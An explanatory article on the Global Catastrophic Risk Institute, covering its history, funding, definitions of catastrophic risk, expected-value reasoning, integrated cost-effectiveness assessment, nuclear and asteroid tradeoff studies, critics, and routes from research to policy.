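# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's approach: studying all the risks together and turning the results into action

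## What GCRI is and what it means by global catastrophic risk

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could significantly harm or destroy human civilization at the global scale. Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid collisions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples, and most researchers study them one at a time. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small nonprofit think tank in the United States, has argued since 2011 that researchers should assess them together, and that the research matters only if people with the power to act can and will use it.

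### The institute

GCRI's founders, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, met at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading professional society for risk researchers. Baum, then a doctoral student in geography, was co-chairing two sessions on global catastrophic risk. Both men wanted to make a career of the subject, and they compared the existing organizations and saw a need for another, as Baum recalls in GCRI's staff profile series, *Meet The Team Tuesdays*. They launched GCRI in 2011. Its stated mission is to develop "the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats." GCRI places itself between scholarship and professional practice, seeking solutions that draw on the best research and fit the decisions people in government and industry face.

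GCRI has always been small. In 2018 it had about 1.5 full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000, according to the forum post *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates*. The team peaked at five in 2021–2022, and GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) put the budget at about $350,000 a year. McKenna Fitzgerald and Andrea Owe then left, which reduced the team to its two founders, Baum and Barrett, according to GCRI's *2023 Annual Report*. In late 2024 Barrett took a post at the US Department of Homeland Security that prevented him from staying on as director of research, Baum wrote in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. Barrett remains a senior advisor, but his move left Baum as the only member of the core team.

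In his letter in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum writes that the institute had considered disbanding. He partly blames a "siloed environment" that favors targeted work on single risks, but he takes full responsibility for GCRI's size and says it could have done a lot differently.

Grant records partly support the complaint about silos. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists major grants from the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation between 2017 and 2022 totaling $975,000, all for work on AI. It also lists $450,000 in grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which carry no project title, and only $53,000 of that dates from after 2021. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that an institute founded to work across the risks has been funded largely to work on one of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants also went mostly to AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding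 by cause area* (2025), the fund allocated about $34 million, with some $29 million for AI, $2.5 million for biosecurity, and the small remainder for everything else, from fertility to other catastrophic risks.

Baum was still executive director in the summer of 2026 (Baum, 2026). His personal website lists seven articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk since April 2025, and an August 2026 report on militaries, written with four co-authors. The site lists no new core staff or new grants.

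### Expected value and the long-term trajectories

Why would anyone build an institute around events that may never happen? Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, answer with ethics before they get to any particular risk. They start from expected value: take each possible outcome of an action, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. In their notation, with the integrals written out,

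$$EV(a) = \sum_{c} P(c) \int_s \int_t U(c,s,t)\, D(c,s,t)\; dt\, ds$$

Here *a* is the action and *c* is one of its possible consequences, which has probability *P(c)*. *U* is the utility at place *s* and time *t*, where utility means welfare, quality of life, or whatever else one thinks ultimately matters. *D* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that lets some welfare count for less than other welfare, for instance because it is far away or far in the future.

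The argument depends mostly on *D*. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a unit of welfare 1,000 years from now counts for about one four-hundred-millionth of a unit today, so the distant future adds almost nothing to the sum. Baum and Barrett set *D* to 1 everywhere, so that welfare counts equally at all times and places. They say this position has rigorous ethical support but also detractors, and they assume it without arguing for it at length. Baum wrote his doctoral dissertation on discounting, so this is unlikely to be an oversight. They also grant that a global catastrophe can matter a great deal to someone who discounts the future heavily. GCRI addresses separately, in its account of how research reduces risk, whether decision-makers need to accept the far-future reasoning at all.

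When *D* is 1, the analysis covers the whole future. Baum and Barrett draw the future as a curve that plots the total welfare of everyone alive at each moment against time. In the status quo trajectory, civilization levels off in roughly its present form and lasts until the warming Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, in about a billion years. A much higher curve represents what they call "something big", such as space colonization or a radical technological breakthrough that allows far more people or far better lives.

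A global catastrophe can change the curve in three ways. Extinction takes it permanently to zero. In survival without recovery, some people live on in a diminished state until Earth becomes uninhabitable, and the loss is nearly as large. In recovery, civilization returns to its earlier level and may still achieve something big, though probably later than it otherwise would have. Even this mildest case begins with billions of deaths or severe misery worldwide. Baum and Barrett mention futures worse than all three, in which total welfare turns negative, but set them aside.

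The area between two curves is the value lost, which could be astronomical. Baum and Barrett say it could even be infinite, because if there is any chance that civilization could last forever, the expected value of protecting it is arguably infinite. This is a problem for their method, since two actions with infinite expected value tie even if one is much more likely to succeed. They acknowledge that such magnitudes make the mathematics harder, and they compare actions by cost-effectiveness instead.

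### Defining the risk

GCRI uses a definition of global catastrophic risk based on scale. The definition appears in *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk summary on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The summary adds that catastrophes that could affect civilization's long-term trajectory are of particular interest, and Baum and Barrett's paper relies mainly on this addition.

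People use the related term "existential risk" in two senses. Baum distinguished them in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published its notes as *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013). The narrow sense is the risk of human extinction. The broad sense, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard, also covers events that permanently reduce what humanity could achieve. Baum and Barrett object to both. The narrow sense fits the word "existential" but leaves out a permanent collapse with survivors, which on their curves is almost as bad as extinction. The broad sense includes such a collapse, but they think "existential" is the wrong word for it because nothing has to cease to exist. They add that the welfare people actually go on to have is what matters, and that unrealised potential has no value in itself.

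Their own preferred term is also incomplete. "Global" describes extent in space but not in time, and it doesn't set a minimum size. A terrorist attack that killed one tourist from each continent would be global in a sense, but nobody uses the term that way. Other writers have set numerical thresholds. Atkinson, in 1999, required the death of at least a quarter of humanity, which today would be about two billion people. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in 2008, put the minimum between ten thousand and ten million deaths, or between a billion and a trillion dollars of damage. The Second World War, which killed tens of millions, is a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard but falls far short of Atkinson's.

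Baum and Barrett call these thresholds arbitrary, which seems fair given that they differ by a factor of at least two hundred. They prefer a definition that Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed in 2014, in which a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and so pushes it into a significantly worse state. The threshold then depends on how an event affects that system, so two wars with the same death toll could fall on different sides of it if only one struck a world with large food reserves and spare manufacturing capacity. This means that nobody can determine the threshold from a casualty count or say in advance exactly where it lies. Baum and Barrett concede that the definition also does not specify how long the worse state lasts.

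So they offer another term, "permanent catastrophe", for any event that permanently lowers total welfare. It matches the ethics exactly and has no minimum size, so a single death could qualify. Although this is the most precise term, they don't campaign for it because they think fights over terminology waste a field's time and any of the terms will do if the analysis is right.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites a 2019 paper on long-term trajectories by Baum and colleagues to include cases where civilization collapses but humanity survives. It sets no universal numerical threshold for collapse. An assessment would have to identify which functions of civilization matter, measure their loss and specify what would count as restoring them. The paper does, however, use "existential" in the broad sense that Baum and Barrett dislike, which covers any permanent loss that drastically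 curtails humanity's potential.

### How bad is a catastrophe that people survive?

The definitions would be a side issue if everyone agreed on which catastrophes are worst. They do not. In a much-cited passage of 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and held that the difference between those two is much greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe at all. As Baum and Barrett read it, the reasoning runs like this:

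1. How bad a catastrophe is depends on all the welfare it removes, in whatever century.
2. Humanity could last so long that nearly all of this welfare lies in the future.
3. After a catastrophe that killed 99% of people, the surviving 1% would quickly rebuild, with no long-term loss.
4. So extinction destroys nearly everything of value, and the 99% catastrophe destroys only a sliver.

Baum and Barrett accept the first two steps, which match their own ethical views, but reject the third. If the survivors never rebuild, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people also removes most of the future, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

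Simple arithmetic, which is not in their paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose civilization would otherwise last a billion years at its present size, with constant welfare per person. Losses can then be counted in years of present-day civilization.

| Event | Years of civilization lost |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 1,000,000,000 |
| 99% die, and the population never recovers | 990,000,000 |
| 99% die, with full recovery after 10,000 years | at most 9,900 |
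| A permanent loss of 0.01% of total welfare | 100,000 |

If the survivors of a catastrophe recover, Parfit is right that extinction would be far worse, by a factor of about a hundred thousand, but if they never recover, it would be only 1% worse. His claim therefore holds only if recovery is very likely. A 10% chance that the survivors never rebuild makes the expected loss from the catastrophe a tenth of the loss from extinction.

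Baum and Barrett write that there is reason to believe recovery from a global catastrophe often would not happen, but they give little evidence for this. Later in the paper, they call the aftermath of such catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the subject. This is enough to cast doubt on Parfit's third step, but not to establish the opposite.

Other writers are more hopeful. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers forecasts of catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, and its author suspects that such an event would not permanently change civilization's course. The Black Death may have killed about that share of the world's people, and Europe's population recovered, which supports this view but is weak evidence about recovering from the loss of 99%. GCRI has criticized *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, for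 its strong belief in civilization's resilience and for stressing only the most extreme scenarios.

GCRI's founders, Baum and Barrett, then extend the argument to much smaller events. Bostrom had written in 2013 that the 1918 flu and the two world wars were unimportant because they barely show on a graph of world population since 1900. Baum and Barrett reply that one should compare the world that followed each event with the world that would have followed without it, rather than look at the graph, and that a small difference adds up to a great deal if it lasts forever. The last row of the table supports them, since a permanent loss of one part in ten thousand outweighs a catastrophe that kills 99% of people but ends in full recovery. But they overstate the point when they call such losses "comparable" to the largest catastrophes, because extinction is still ten thousand times worse in this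 example.

The lasting effects of a catastrophe can also be good or bad. Baum told GiveWell that a smaller catastrophe might draw attention to a danger and help prevent later ones. The reply to Bostrom shows that the world wars could have mattered enormously for the long term, but no one has worked out whether they made the long term worse.

The hardest version is a choice between (A) saving one life for certain and (B) a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction. Baum and Barrett think choices like this are quite plausible when the risks have very low probabilities. If only people now alive count, the options are nearly equal, because B saves an average of 0.8 lives in a world of about eight billion people. If future people count equally, B seems vastly better, and Parfit's and Bostrom's reasoning clearly favours it.

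But a rescued person also has a future, and perhaps descendants. If saving that one life left the population larger by about one person for the rest of history, A would do slightly better than B even over a billion years. If limits on food or space kept the population at a fixed size, the rescue would add nobody in the long run, and A would need some other lasting effect to match B. Baum and Barrett say only that B is not obviously better, and that the answer could depend on details such as whose life is saved. They leave the comparison as an important open question that the literature has largely not explored.

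## Assessing all the risks together

Anyone who spends money on one danger and not another faces a milder version of the choice between saving one life and slightly lowering the odds of extinction. GCRI approaches such choices through integrated assessment, which combines several lines of research in one study to answer a practical question, in this case which actions best reduce the total risk. Baum (2015), in *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?*, called it the institute's flagship project and illustrated it with a familiar disagreement. Some people think the biggest risks come from emerging technologies and want more research on safe AI, while others think the biggest risk is global warming and want a carbon tax. A specialist in only one of these subjects can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on both.

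### Four questions

Baum and Barrett build their assessment on four questions: what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. Listing the risks is relatively easy. Baum and Barrett sort them into four categories by the role people play in causing the harm.

| Category | How the harm comes about | Examples | Actions that reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Side effects of very many small actions | Climate change, biodiversity loss | Clean energy, clean agriculture |
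| Technology disasters | A few misapplications of a powerful technology | AI, biotechnology, geoengineering | Safe designs, technology governance |
| Large-scale violence | Intentional harm | Nuclear war, biological war, bioterrorism | Arms control, better international relations |
| Natural disasters | Causes other than human action | Pandemics, asteroid collisions, solar storms | Prevention, societal resilience |

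The grouping is useful because one action often works against several risks in the same category. Clean energy and diets with fewer animal products help against climate change, biodiversity loss and ocean acidification, though not against toxic industrial chemicals. Pandemics fit the grouping less well. A pandemic counts as a natural disaster if the virus jumps from an animal, a technology disaster if it escapes from a laboratory, and large-scale violence if someone releases it on purpose, but the same vaccines might help in all three cases.

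Estimating the size of the risks is much harder, even for asteroids, which Baum and Barrett consider perhaps the best understood risk. They single out a 2016 study by Reinhardt and colleagues, who combined probability distributions for an asteroid's diameter, density, speed and angle of impact, and for the density of the ground it hits. Earlier studies had found that only asteroids at least a kilometer wide could cause a cataclysm. Reinhardt and colleagues found that 300 meters could be enough, and that most of the risk comes from asteroids between those two sizes. But they defined a cataclysm as an impact of at least 200 megatons, and nobody knows what such an impact would do to civilization.

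That gap can greatly change the answer. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the think tank RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimate that an asteroid about 300 meters wide hits Earth about once every 100,000 years and devastates an area the size of a country. They estimate that one about 3,000 meters wide, which would cause global devastation, hits once every 10 million years. So even for asteroids, the frequency of a global catastrophe could vary a hundredfold depending on where the threshold lies between those sizes.

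Deciding what to do about a risk requires knowing more than its size. An action may barely reduce a large risk, or cost so much that the money would do more good elsewhere. Baum and Barrett therefore also ask about actions and their effects, and they regard these questions as the ones that ultimately matter.

### Cost-effectiveness and the knapsack

To compare actions, Baum and Barrett adapt a formula from a 2017 paper by Barrett:

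$$ECE(a) = \frac{P_{gc}(*) - P_{gc}(a)}{C(a)} \times X$$

The expected cost-effectiveness of action *a*, *ECE(a)*, is the reduction in the probability of a global catastrophe, divided by the action's cost, *C(a)*, and multiplied by the severity of a global catastrophe, *X*. *P<sub>gc</sub>(\*)* is the probability without the action, and *P<sub>gc</sub>(a)* is the probability with it.

*X* may be enormous or even infinite, but it is the same for every action, so it cancels when one divides the score of action *a* by the score of action *b*:

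$$\frac{ECE(a)}{ECE(b)} = \frac{[P_{gc}(*) - P_{gc}(a)]\,/\,C(a)}{[P_{gc}(*) - P_{gc}(b)]\,/\,C(b)}$$

A foundation can therefore choose between two arms control proposals without first estimating how many people might live over the next billion years.

Baum and Barrett add two caveats. The formula uses the same *X* for all catastrophes, even though they differ in severity. If *X* is infinite, it is debatable whether *X/X* equals 1, so the cancellation may fail. They say a complete analysis would account for both, but they do not attempt one.

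The single *X* is the more serious limitation for a method meant to compare different risks. By the arithmetic used earlier for Parfit's example, extinction is about 100,000 times worse than a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and ends in full recovery. If one action prevents extinction and another prevents the recoverable catastrophe, their severities do not cancel out of the comparison, and a difference that large could outweigh any difference in cost or probability.

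The formula also counts only changes in probability, so it has no obvious place for actions that make a catastrophe milder, such as storing food. The resilience-based definition that Baum and Barrett favor partly solves this, because fewer events would count as global catastrophes in a more resilient world.

A budget usually has to cover several actions, so scoring them one at a time isn't enough. Baum and Barrett treat the choice as a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle in operations research where the goal is to find the set of items with the highest total value that fits in a bag. In an invented example, a funder has a budget of 10 and must pay for each action in full or not at all.

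| Action | Cost | Cut in the probability of catastrophe (percentage points) | Cut per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| B | 5 | 0.06 | 0.0120 |
| C | 4 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

A uses the whole budget and cuts the probability by 0.10 points. B and C together cost 9 and cut it by 0.11, so they are the better purchase. But suppose B also raises another catastrophic risk by 0.03 points. B and C together then cut the total by only 0.08, and A is the better purchase. C still has the best ratio of benefit to cost, but alone it cuts the total by only 0.05 and leaves more than half the budget unspent. Someone who studied only the risk that B was meant to reduce would miss its effect on the other risk and wrongly choose B and C.

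### Synergies and tradeoffs

An action that lowers one risk but raises another, as B does, is a risk-risk tradeoff. GCRI calls it a risk-risk synergy when one action lowers several risks. Baum and Barrett's main example of a synergy is societal resilience.

One way to increase resilience is to keep civilization running through a disaster. Many catastrophes would damage factories, halt shipping or kill workers, so spare capacity in supply chains would help against all of them. Other measures help against fewer risks. Hardening an electricity grid protects it from solar storms and from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear weapon, but does nothing about a pandemic. The other way to increase resilience is to help survivors get by locally if global civilization fails. Nuclear war, an asteroid collision and a large volcanic eruption could each block sunlight and ruin harvests, and a food stockpile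 would be useful after any of them. Resilience does not help if the initial disaster kills everyone, but Baum and Barrett think this is true of only a small portion of the risks, including a physics experiment gone wrong and a hostile superintelligence.

Synergies make the assessment easier. If food stockpiles help after both nuclear war and a volcanic eruption, a government can decide they are worth having without knowing which is more likely. It still needs numbers to decide whether stockpiles are a better use of money than, for example, arms control.

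Tradeoffs make the risks harder to assess together, because whether an action raises or lowers the total risk can depend on the size of each effect. Baum (2019) examined one such case in detail in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. A nuclear explosion might push an asteroid headed for Earth off course, but the explosives are physically the same as nuclear weapons, and a program to keep them ready could make war more likely or more destructive. Baum asked how much the program would reduce asteroid risk, given that other deflection techniques exist, and how it would affect the risk of violent conflict, both through its effect on nuclear disarmament and through the possible use of the weapons in war.

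Baum found that nuclear explosives may be necessary only for the largest and most imminent asteroid collisions, which are very rare and very severe. He could not determine whether nuclear weapons raise or lower the risk from conflict, because they make major wars worse but may also deter them, and nobody knows which effect matters more. The study therefore reaches no firm conclusion about the total risk. In a summary on the institute's website, Baum says he thinks, with low confidence, that a nuclear deflection program would tend to increase the total risk.

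Baum reasonably says the study's value lies more in its framework than in its numbers. A planner could use the framework to see which facts would change the decision. But the analysis left unclear whether the program would do more good than harm, even in a favorable case where one of the risks compared was the best-quantified catastrophic risk there is. The other tradeoffs on GCRI's list look no easier to assess. Nuclear power can reduce climate change but spread the means to build weapons, and a world government might improve cooperation or become a global tyranny.

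The risks can also interact. Baum's website lists a 2013 study of a "double catastrophe", in which a nuclear war or pandemic causes a society to collapse while it is using geoengineering to cool the planet. With nobody maintaining the cooling, temperatures would rebound when the survivors were least able to cope. A table with one probability for each risk would not show this danger, which comes from the combination.

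For these reasons, Baum and Barrett restate their questions, asking what the systems of risk are, how big they are, which suites of actions can reduce the total risk, and by how much. Choosing actions is still a knapsack problem, but the value of each action now depends on which others are chosen.

### What GCRI has built

The 2015 plan had three steps: analyze the risks, evaluate the actions that might reduce them, and compare those actions with what people are already doing. The last step addresses what GCRI calls additionality, since an action that governments would take anyway adds little, however useful it is. Baum expected the best action to vary with a person's abilities and opportunities, so the assessment might never produce a single ranking for everyone. He warned that a group as small as GCRI would not finish the assessment quickly.

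He offered nuclear war as the best example of the work, and GCRI has studied it further than most of its other topics. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios for how such a war could begin. In six, a state deliberately strikes first after a crisis or conventional war has escalated, either intentionally or by accident. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already happened and launches what it takes to be retaliation. The paper also lists 60 historical incidents, one of which, the Second World War, was an actual nuclear war. Another is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as a missile and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report it.

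Eleven of the 14 scenarios involve some kind of mistake, which Baum and colleagues take as a reason to question how reliable nuclear deterrence is. The count alone is weak evidence, since eleven unlikely scenarios could together be less probable than a single likely one. Weighing them would require probabilities, which Baum and colleagues decline to give. They say that estimates would have required considerable guesswork, partly because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Some historians think many came very close, while others think none has since 1945.

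The model suggests changes that would help in every scenario, such as lower tensions between nuclear-armed states and a stronger norm against using nuclear weapons. It can't show which policy to fund, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. They list further work needed on the severity of nuclear war, the size of other relevant risks, and the cost and effectiveness of policies. Baum and Barrett addressed severity in a companion model, also from 2018. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes it as covering the full range of effects, from the local damage of the explosions to nuclear winter and changes in global politics.

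GCRI appears never to have completed the full assessment. *Global Catastrophes* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) still presented it as a research agenda. The summary of *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* (Baum, 2021), a follow-up to the asteroid study, describes an "acute shortage of cross-cutting analysis." Neither the five publications in GCRI's 2024 annual report nor the works Baum listed on his website in the summer of 2026 include a completed assessment. GCRI does have a method, detailed models of some individual risks, and a few studies of how particular risks connect.

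### RAND's assessment for the US government

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment, and they commissioned a study of several catastrophic risks together from a research center that RAND runs for the department. The law defines global catastrophic risk in almost the same words GCRI uses.

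Willis and 18 colleagues reviewed the published research on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that human activity has been increasing the total risk and will probably keep doing so over the next decade. The risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes, however, should stay constant or fall. They identify interactions among the hazards as one of four main drivers of change in risk, and they expect AI to amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

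The team went further than GCRI on the first two questions by covering all six hazards in a finished report, but they were cautious about the numbers and devoted a section to explaining why they do not focus on probabilities. On the other two questions, they offer less than GCRI's method calls for. Their summary lists ways to reduce each risk but not how much each option would cost or how much it would help, so a reader could not use it to fill the knapsack. It also lists the options hazard by hazard, which makes synergies harder to see. Food stockpiles appear under nuclear war, greater resilience under asteroids, and replacement resources for survivors under supervolcanoes, although a single program might provide all three.

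Baum complained about a siloed environment in the same year that RAND's report came out. He added that siloed work can even be counterproductive, by reducing one risk while increasing another, a problem his asteroid study had examined. The RAND report complicates his complaint a little, because Congress did want someone to look across the risks and the government funded the work, but it went to a large organization with specialists in every hazard.

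### Can the method survive its critics?

The method requires many numbers, and researchers debated in the journal *Futures* in 2020 whether anyone can supply them. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox evaluated the methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophes. They found no single best method, and complained that people in the field keep citing figures from poor applications of existing methods. Baum replied that the best methods are also the hardest to implement, so better estimates will require a larger investment in analysis. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability.

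Both replies are reasonable, but the first is awkward for GCRI. An integrated assessment needs good estimates for every risk and for the effect of every action on every risk, so it requires much more of the most demanding kind of work. RAND's review shows how far we are from having such estimates. Published figures for the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. A policy that halved the risk would cut the probability by 40 points at the upper figure and by almost nothing at the lower one, so policies can't be ranked reliably. The claim that decisions often don't need a probability fits synergies well, but it doesn't help with tradeoffs, where the decision depends on which of two uncertain effects is larger.

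Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the field more broadly in 2021. They object to expected value calculations because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives can justify almost anything, and because the results depend on guesses that nobody can check. They also object to models that treat threats as separate events that strike from outside. In their view, a catastrophe depends just as much on how vulnerable and exposed a society is, how it responds, and how one failure sets off another.

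The objection about expected value still applies to GCRI's approach, though less than it might seem. Because *X* cancels, the huge numbers don't affect a choice between two ways of preventing similar catastrophes. But the method has to rely on them when the catastrophes differ in severity, or when the alternative is to spend the money on something else, such as saving a life today.

The objection to treating threats one by one does not apply to GCRI's systems approach. Baum and Barrett called for the analysis of whole systems of risk more than three years before Cremer and Kemp wrote. Their favorite example, resilience, concerns the vulnerability of societies rather than any particular threat. But GCRI avoids the objection more in design than in practice. Its nuclear war models, the most developed part of the assessment, cover a single risk. Baum did consider two risks together in the asteroid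 study, but he could not tell which outweighed the other.

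## How GCRI expects research to reduce risk

Even a finished assessment reduces risk only if someone acts on it. GCRI's founders care about catastrophe largely for the sake of the distant future, but most people don't seem to find that reason compelling. This is a problem for GCRI if there is no other reason to act. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, asks how much it matters.

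### Does anyone have to care about the far future?

According to the far future argument, people should prevent catastrophes to improve civilization's path over thousands to billions of years. Baum calls the argument sound and doubts only that practical work depends on it.

Baum's best evidence that many people don't share the concern is a 1996 study by Johannesson and Johansson. Its participants discounted lives saved 20 years from now at 25% a year, and lives saved 100 years from now at 8%. At those rates, a life saved in 20 years counts for about 1/87 of a life saved today, and a life saved in a century for about 1/2,200. Tonn and colleagues found in 2006 that people think humanity should plan mainly for the next 20 years or so. Baum admits that none of the research he cites tested the far future argument directly.

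He then went through eight groups of risks and asked when each catastrophe could happen, what else people would gain from preventing it, and which measures are so costly that only their benefits to the far future might justify them.

| Risk | When it could happen | Gains people already want | Costly measures that may need the far future argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Near or far future | Lower energy bills, better health | Moving all industry off fossil fuels |
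| Emerging technologies | Near future | Rules that also cover other technologies | Giving up the technologies |
| Large-scale violence | Near or far future | Economic growth, less violence of every kind | Immediate nuclear disarmament, if it led to more small wars |
| Pandemics | Near or far future | Better public health | Permanent blockades of island countries |
| Natural disasters | Near or far future | Protection from smaller disasters | Advanced refuges, drilling to cool supervolcanoes |
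| Physics experiments | Near future | Money saved by not running them | None found |
| Contact with extraterrestrials | Near or far future | Science, entertainment | None found |
| Unknown risks | Near or far future | Protection from known risks | Time capsules that return from space in the far future |

Almost all of these catastrophes could happen in the near future. The exceptions are events such as the warming of the Sun and replies to messages sent to very distant civilizations. Baum concludes that people could reduce much of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without appealing to the far future. He bases this judgment on a list of examples and leaves measuring the share to later research.

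The conclusion also relies on a broad definition of "near." Baum's far future begins several millennia from now, so a catastrophe 300 years away counts as near, although the people in the 1996 study would barely have cared about it. He concedes that people often care little even about events decades away, which is why he emphasizes the other gains so heavily.

One row of the table has become less clear-cut since COVID-19. Baum and Vanessa Adams found in a 2023 paper, which Baum summarizes in *Publications*, that China and Western Australia had shown that refuges can protect populations during a pandemic. Governments there were protecting people already alive, so a temporary blockade evidently doesn't need the far future argument, though a permanent one still might.

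### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Baum's paper and reach a similar conclusion with numbers. They object that if losing future generations outweighs everything else, as the far future argument holds, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They recommend the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for things like road safety.

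Their calculation concerns a ten-year US program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the program to cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, or at least five-ninths of humanity.

1. Suppose the program lowers the probability of such a catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
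3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the program passes even if future generations count for nothing.

The first number is the least well supported. On these assumptions, the program breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so the program would have to remove roughly a thirtieth of it. That seems modest if 1.85% is about right, but the figure comes from Toby Ord's estimates, and RAND's review showed that published estimates for nuclear war alone differ enormously.

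Shulman and Thornley would also shorten Baum's list of measures that need concern for the far future to justify them. They think switching from fossil fuels to renewable energy would pay for itself if countries coordinated. Refuges stay on the list because they would save only a small fraction of the people alive in a catastrophe. They suggest that governments spend on refuges whatever citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. People's willingness to pay may be easier to increase than the discounting studies suggest. In one survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

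Baum says it does not matter why people take an action that helps the far future. This is true of any single action, but motives also affect which actions people choose. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government trying to save lives in the near term would therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than a government concerned only with humanity's long-term survival would.

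A good ratio of benefits to costs isn't enough to make people act. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that many people would benefit from a safer world but few have an interest in working for one, since whoever does the work bears much of the cost and gets only a small share of the benefit.

### Three routes from research to action

Baum and Barrett describe three ways around this difficulty, which they call direct, indirect and very indirect. In the direct approach, researchers take their results to decision-makers, who use them. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev said he acted against nuclear risk partly because of research on nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. But the astronomer Carl Sagan had done a great deal to publicize that research at the height of his fame, and few risk analysts can expect such help.

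The direct approach fails when decision-makers have different ethics or don't want to hear the findings. A more precise estimate won't persuade someone who rejects climate science for political or economic reasons. Even a receptive audience may do nothing. Baum points out that economists spent decades calculating the best carbon tax while the actual tax in most of the world was zero.

The indirect approach is mainstreaming, which means building a low-priority issue into one that people already treat as a priority. Specialists in natural hazards developed it for communities that were vulnerable to disasters but cared more about economic development. A town that won't adopt a hurricane plan may still accept protection from storm surges as part of its urban planning. Baum and Barrett's example for catastrophic risk is the Ukraine crisis of 2014, when renewed tension between the United States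 and Russia gave researchers an opening to discuss nuclear war. Many people had believed that danger ended with the Cold War. Baum and Barrett also suggest raising the risks of advanced AI in debates about unemployment.

Mainstreaming depends on linking a risk to something people already care about, and their concerns fade. The Ukraine example also covers only how to get people's attention. A crisis that makes Americans listen to warnings about nuclear war can make an arms control agreement with Russia harder to reach.

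The very indirect approach relies on co-benefits, which are benefits of an action that are unrelated to the catastrophe. Walking or cycling instead of driving saves energy and improves health. Using less energy at home saves money. Nobody has to mention climate change, so the approach can work on people who don't care about it.

The approach fails when an action's drawbacks outweigh its side benefits, as with most of the last column of Baum's table. It can also fail when people can get the benefit some other way. For example, someone who wants exercise can drive to a gym. Baum cites a 2007 study by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that many cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would save money for whoever made them. That finding supports the approach but raises the question of why so many people had not already made the cuts.

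### Listening to the people who would have to act

Whichever route researchers take, Baum and Barrett want them to talk with stakeholders, meaning anyone who plays an important part in decisions about a risk, such as officials, citizens, business leaders and engineers. Researchers should share their results and learn what the stakeholders can do, what they want and what constrains them.

Researchers then use the answers to update the assessment. If an institution cannot take an action, they drop that action from the list. If the institution could act but is reluctant, the action will take more money or time, because someone has to persuade the institution.

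The earlier knapsack example shows how much this can matter. With a budget of 10, the best purchase was B and C, which cost 5 and 4. Suppose the officials responsible for B are reluctant, and winning them over would cost another 2. B and C would then cost 11, which is over budget, so the funder should buy A instead, even though the risks haven't changed.

Baum applied similar thinking to nuclear winter. He looked for ways to deter war without arsenals large enough to cause a nuclear winter, and he framed his proposal to appeal to nuclear-armed states, an approach he called "ethics with strategy."

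If researchers take this too far and drop or mark down everything officials dislike, they will end up recommending what officials were going to do anyway, which adds nothing by GCRI's test of additionality.

### What GCRI can show for it

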